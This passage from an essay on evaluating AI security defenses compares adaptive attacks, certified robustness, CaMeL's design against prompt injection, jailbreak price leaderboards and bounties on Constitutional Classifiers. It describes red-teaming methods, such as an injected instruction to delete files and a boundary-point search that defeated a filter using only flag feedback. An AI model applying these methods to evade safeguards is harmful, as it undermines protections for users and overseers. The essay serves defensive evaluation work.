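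RTV separated the attack on JBShield from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. But the attackers had designed that attack for a different defense, so this result is weak evidence that RTV is robust. Derya and Sunar therefore designed another attack with full knowledge of RTV. It had to suppress the refusal signal enough for the model to comply, while keeping all 15 numbers close to normal. The best version succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

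This attack is adaptive in the strict sense, because the attacker knows the defense and the objective targets its central idea. Derya and Sunar also explain that the attack should be difficult because its two goals conflict. They don't claim that using more numbers makes a detector secure, and earlier researchers had beaten detectors that use thousands of numbers.

The test is still narrow, covering only GCG-type attacks and not persuasion, role-play or other attacks in ordinary language. RTV might detect such prompts, but a failed GCG attack is weak evidence that it would. RTV's inventors also ran the attack themselves, as JBShield's had. The 7% is best read as an early upper bound on RTV's robustness that other attackers have yet to test.

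The independent test of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues is weaker. On the small open model they used, the ordinary attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack, a single handwritten template, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Since it did worse than the ordinary attack, it was probably poorly adapted. They present the result as one small data point and note that they haven't tried a stronger optimized attack.

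### Reviewers and inventors

Peer reviewers may have caused some of this change, but there is no good measure of their influence. ICLR and ICML publish reviews, so someone could count how often reviewers of language-model defenses ask for adaptive attacks and check how authors respond, but nobody seems to have done this for 2026. Conferences do accept work that argues for the norm. USENIX Security published the study by Nasr and colleagues, and ICML accepted a benchmark by Jain and colleagues in which attackers learn from refusals.

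It is also harder to tell how the defenses' developers responded than it was in 2020, when nearly all the developers of the 13 image defenses confirmed the attacks. Nasr and colleagues notified the companies whose models they used in the contest, but they don't report asking the developers of the 12 defenses to check the attacks.

However, Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks, had helped invent StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped organize the contest, had written the 2024 guide that the study cites for prompt sandwiching. Both signed a paper reporting that these defenses fail, a clearer concession than most inventors of broken defenses make.

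## Must a defense hold against the strongest attacker?

The expectation that a defense must withstand adaptive attacks rests on four premises: a claim of security is about the worst case, the attacker knows the defense, the attacker has plenty of computing power, and the people who propose a defense should attack it themselves. Critics, including some who work on securing real systems, have challenged all four.

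### Worst cases and raised costs

If a filter misses only one message in a million, a spammer who finds that message can still send it to a million people. For the same reason, cryptographers call a scheme secure only if no attacker within a stated limit on computation can break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* applies this reasoning to language models.

Critics answer that many defenders only want to make attacks require more resources. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) starts from the view that any attack succeeds with enough resources. A sensible attacker then picks the attack that needs the fewest resources, and a sensible defender deals with the most likely threats first. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an email filter that caught spammers who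 deliberately misspelled telltale words. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but it was worth having because the trick was common at the time.

The critics are right about such filters, but anyone who claims that a defense makes attacks harder still has to measure how much effort it takes to get around it. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of known jailbreaks, and an attacker needs ten minutes to find a rewording that gets through. Once the attacker posts the rewording online, everyone else can use it without having to search for one. A test on known jailbreaks can't distinguish this filter from one that takes ten months to get around, because both would block 95%.

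Defenses can also make some attacks easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mislabels 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary network, so this attack works more than twice as often on it. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper describing the attack, disagreed with the others about how much such errors matter. He thought attackers care more about how easily they can find and repeat an error than about how many errors there are, and that developers should choose a model by estimating how often they will face an attacker.

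The figures for these two networks show how that choice works. Suppose that attackers supply a share p of the inputs and always beat the ordinary network. The two networks are equally accurate overall when

$$95.2\,(1-p) = 87.3\,(1-p) + 45.8\,p$$

This gives a p of about 15%, so adversarial training is worth using only if attackers supply more than that share of the inputs. For a different pair of models, Gilmer and colleagues give a threshold of 7.1%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a developer who considers missing one malicious program worse than a hundred false alarms should switch to adversarial training at a much lower p.

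### Secrets, query limits and bans

Researchers follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the defense, because secrets leak. But companies keep many details private and can watch who uses their systems. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the final decision is delayed, so a spammer gets little feedback. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban someone the first time they upload a forbidden picture. In a talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to study real systems like these, where the attacker may not know the model and can hardly query it.

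Keeping a defense secret seems to help little on its own, since attackers without full knowledge still usually got past MELON and several of the image detectors studied in 2017.

Query limits and bans are more useful because they can work even if the attacker knows about them, which makes them compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. An adaptive test can include them by giving the attacker a fixed number of queries and accounts. The test should also let the attacker develop attacks on another model first, since that requires no queries to the defended one. But researchers who propose a new filter can't promise that everyone who installs it will also ban suspicious users, so they should test the filter without bans or state that their result depends on them.

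A company can also repair a defense after seeing an attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves last has a large advantage, and that some detectors might still be useful if their owner keeps retraining them, even if they fail against an informed attacker. Repairing defenses this way works for spam, where the first thousand messages do little damage and the company soon notices them. It works badly if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, and not at all for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

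### Attackers who take the cheap route

People who test defenses usually allow the attacker ample computing power. Critics reply that real attackers rarely need it.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to changes too small for people to notice, and found none. Papers on image defenses often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. That attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to make photographs of the license plate unreadable.

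Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had classified with low confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

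*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection systems and concludes that most defenses against gradient-based attacks on them have large drawbacks and little benefit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics who meant no harm carried out some of the best-known "real-world" attacks.

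This evidence is weaker than it looks. Successful evasions may go unreported because victims never notice them. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page that an attacker had optimized until the detector classified it as safe with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

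An attack can be adaptive without using gradients or many resources. The phishing contestants adapted to the detector by querying it, and people who write jailbreaks do the same when they revise a message after a refusal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. AI agents that write attacks also make expertise easier to get, so a survey of what attackers did in 2022 is a poor guide to what they will do next.

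Easy attacks outside the stated bound are a better argument against narrow threat models than against adaptive attacks. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its bound. When they changed only the background and left the digit easy to read, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image usually fooled it within about six tries. These attacks exceed the bound, so they don't refute the original claim, but they show that it would be of little use to someone trying to block forbidden pictures.

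### Who should do the attacking

*The Attacker Moves Second* advises a defense's inventors, who know it best, to spend time trying to break it by hand before they publish. But breaking it would undermine their own paper, and this can weaken their testing even if they are honest. People naturally keep looking for bugs when results are bad and stop looking for flaws once results are good.

Outsiders have the opposite incentive. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. But outsiders need access and permission. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021 came with public code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain in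 *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks of commercial models to the companies behind them.

Outsiders can't examine hundreds of new defenses a year, so inventors' attacks on their own defenses are still needed as a first filter. But these attacks should count as weaker evidence than independent ones.

### Proving a bound

A mathematical proof of robustness removes the need to find a good attack. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

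The proof works because a small change to the image barely changes the overall collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much either. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and every other label gets at most p_B. Then no change with a Euclidean distance smaller than R can alter the result, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

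Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share of the votes into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If the vote is 99% to 1%, R rises to 1.16.

The vote shares are estimates from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per photograph, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. The table shows their results on ImageNet, where a comparable ordinary network classifies about 76% of images correctly.

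| Noise (σ) | Accuracy without an attack | Distance guaranteed | Images correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the classifier less accurate. Better components have since reduced this loss of accuracy. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a generative model to remove the noise before classification and guaranteed 71% accuracy against perturbations within a distance of 0.5.

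No adaptive attack within the stated distance can lower these certified accuracy figures, so a referee should check the proof and the code instead of asking for an adaptive attack. But the guaranteed distance is small. An ImageNet photograph typically has about 150,000 color values, and a Euclidean distance of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by a third of one brightness level. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who repaints the background, and Euclidean distance has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks.

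### Limiting what a deceived model can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defense that assumes text can deceive a language model and limits the consequences. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the meeting notes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds Bob's address and the document's name, and sends the document. A second model reads the notes and supplies the address and name, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

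If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete all files, it has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker could still trick the second model into returning a false address for Bob. The rules then have to catch the error, for example by blocking a confidential document from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted source. CaMeL therefore guarantees that injected text can't add actions to the program or send data where the rules forbid it, if the software and the rules are correct.

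With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% without it, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they require approval for too many actions, the user may start approving everything. CaMeL is a poor fit for tasks where the agent can't plan its next step until it has read untrusted text. It also doesn't prevent an injection from making a summary false, and it gives no protection against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user.

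An adaptive attack on a system with a guarantee should target whatever the guarantee doesn't cover. That includes badly written rules, false details that the rules allow, and indirect leaks, such as when an outsider can infer a secret from whether the agent takes a certain step.

### The price of a break

Researchers can also report what a successful attack costs, which would directly test the claim that a defense makes attacks expensive. But Apruzzese and colleagues found only 3 papers that gave this cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' own work.

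FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) gives prices for attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play and encoded text, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker combined the same blocks by hand into 500 more. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

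| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated price of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The low prices are strong evidence of weakness. At 63 successes in 1,000, an attacker with this toolkit needs about 16 random tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, and an expert usually needs only one or two. The high prices are much less conclusive, because the true success rate could still be about 0.3% even when 1,000 random attacks all fail. The data therefore only set a minimum price for someone who keeps attacking in the same way.

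Timm and colleagues' leaderboard is a static evaluation. Because of the expense, they left out every method that revises an attack after seeing the model's response, although they consider such methods especially effective against the most robust models. They say that a model that fails the evaluation lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing doesn't make a model secure.

Their automated judge also missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests might therefore score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

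Later results use other measures. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give an attacker about an even chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. This is again weaker than an adaptive test.

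Time is a better measure of human effort. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every leading system it tested, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. That is progress, though a test that checks only whether a jailbreak exists would record no change.

A jailbreak that takes little effort may also gain the attacker very little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

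### Bounties on deployed safeguards

Companies often test finished products by paying people to break them. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both what the user writes and what the model answers. In the first test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

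That version also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical one. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the new version cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the new system. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first bounty's result was therefore no evidence about the later system.

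A referee would like that the attackers in these tests were independent, faced the whole system and had a reason to win, but would also ask what they knew about the filters, whether anyone had run an optimized attack, and whether other researchers could repeat the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that companies give human attackers the details of every defense in place. The prize was also small for the effort involved. If one person had won the full $15,000, it would have come to about $5 for each hour that all the participants spent, and a government or terrorist group might value a jailbreak far more.

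An automated attack later succeeded where most of these people had failed. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers using only feedback on whether the filter had flagged each query. By a referee's standard, this breaks the filter. But the search triggered many flags, so a company that bans accounts for repeated flags might have stopped it. A claim about the filter alone and a claim about the whole service therefore need separate tests.

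Repeated rounds of outside attack and repair do seem to have worked. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had until recently been pessimistic about such defenses, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

### Matching the test to the claim

The four premises hold for some claims about a defense and not for others.

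| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| No change within this bound can fool the model | A mathematical proof |
| The defense withstands attackers who know how it works | Strong adaptive attacks on the complete, final defense, preferably by outsiders too |
| It withstands attackers with limited knowledge or few queries | Adaptive attacks within those limits, with reasons to think the limits will hold |
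| Breaking it costs at least a certain amount | Adaptive attacks with a full account of computation and labor |
| It stops attacks that are common today | A recent sample of real attacks |
| This model is easier to break than that one with a given toolkit | The same fixed attacks on both |

Only the last two claims can be supported without an adaptive attack or a proof. They can still be valuable. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a defense against attackers with limited knowledge is worth having, because such attackers are common. A company choosing a spam filter may not need stronger evidence than this. A developer who releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs much stronger evidence, because one successful attack may be too many and the attacker can keep trying in private.

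Researchers who run only a weaker test should state its limits in the abstract as well as in the threat model. A fixed test can support the claim "Blocks 94% of the jailbreaks in a public collection from March", but not "Robust to jailbreaks". Researchers should include the collection's date because attackers will change their methods once enough people use the defense.
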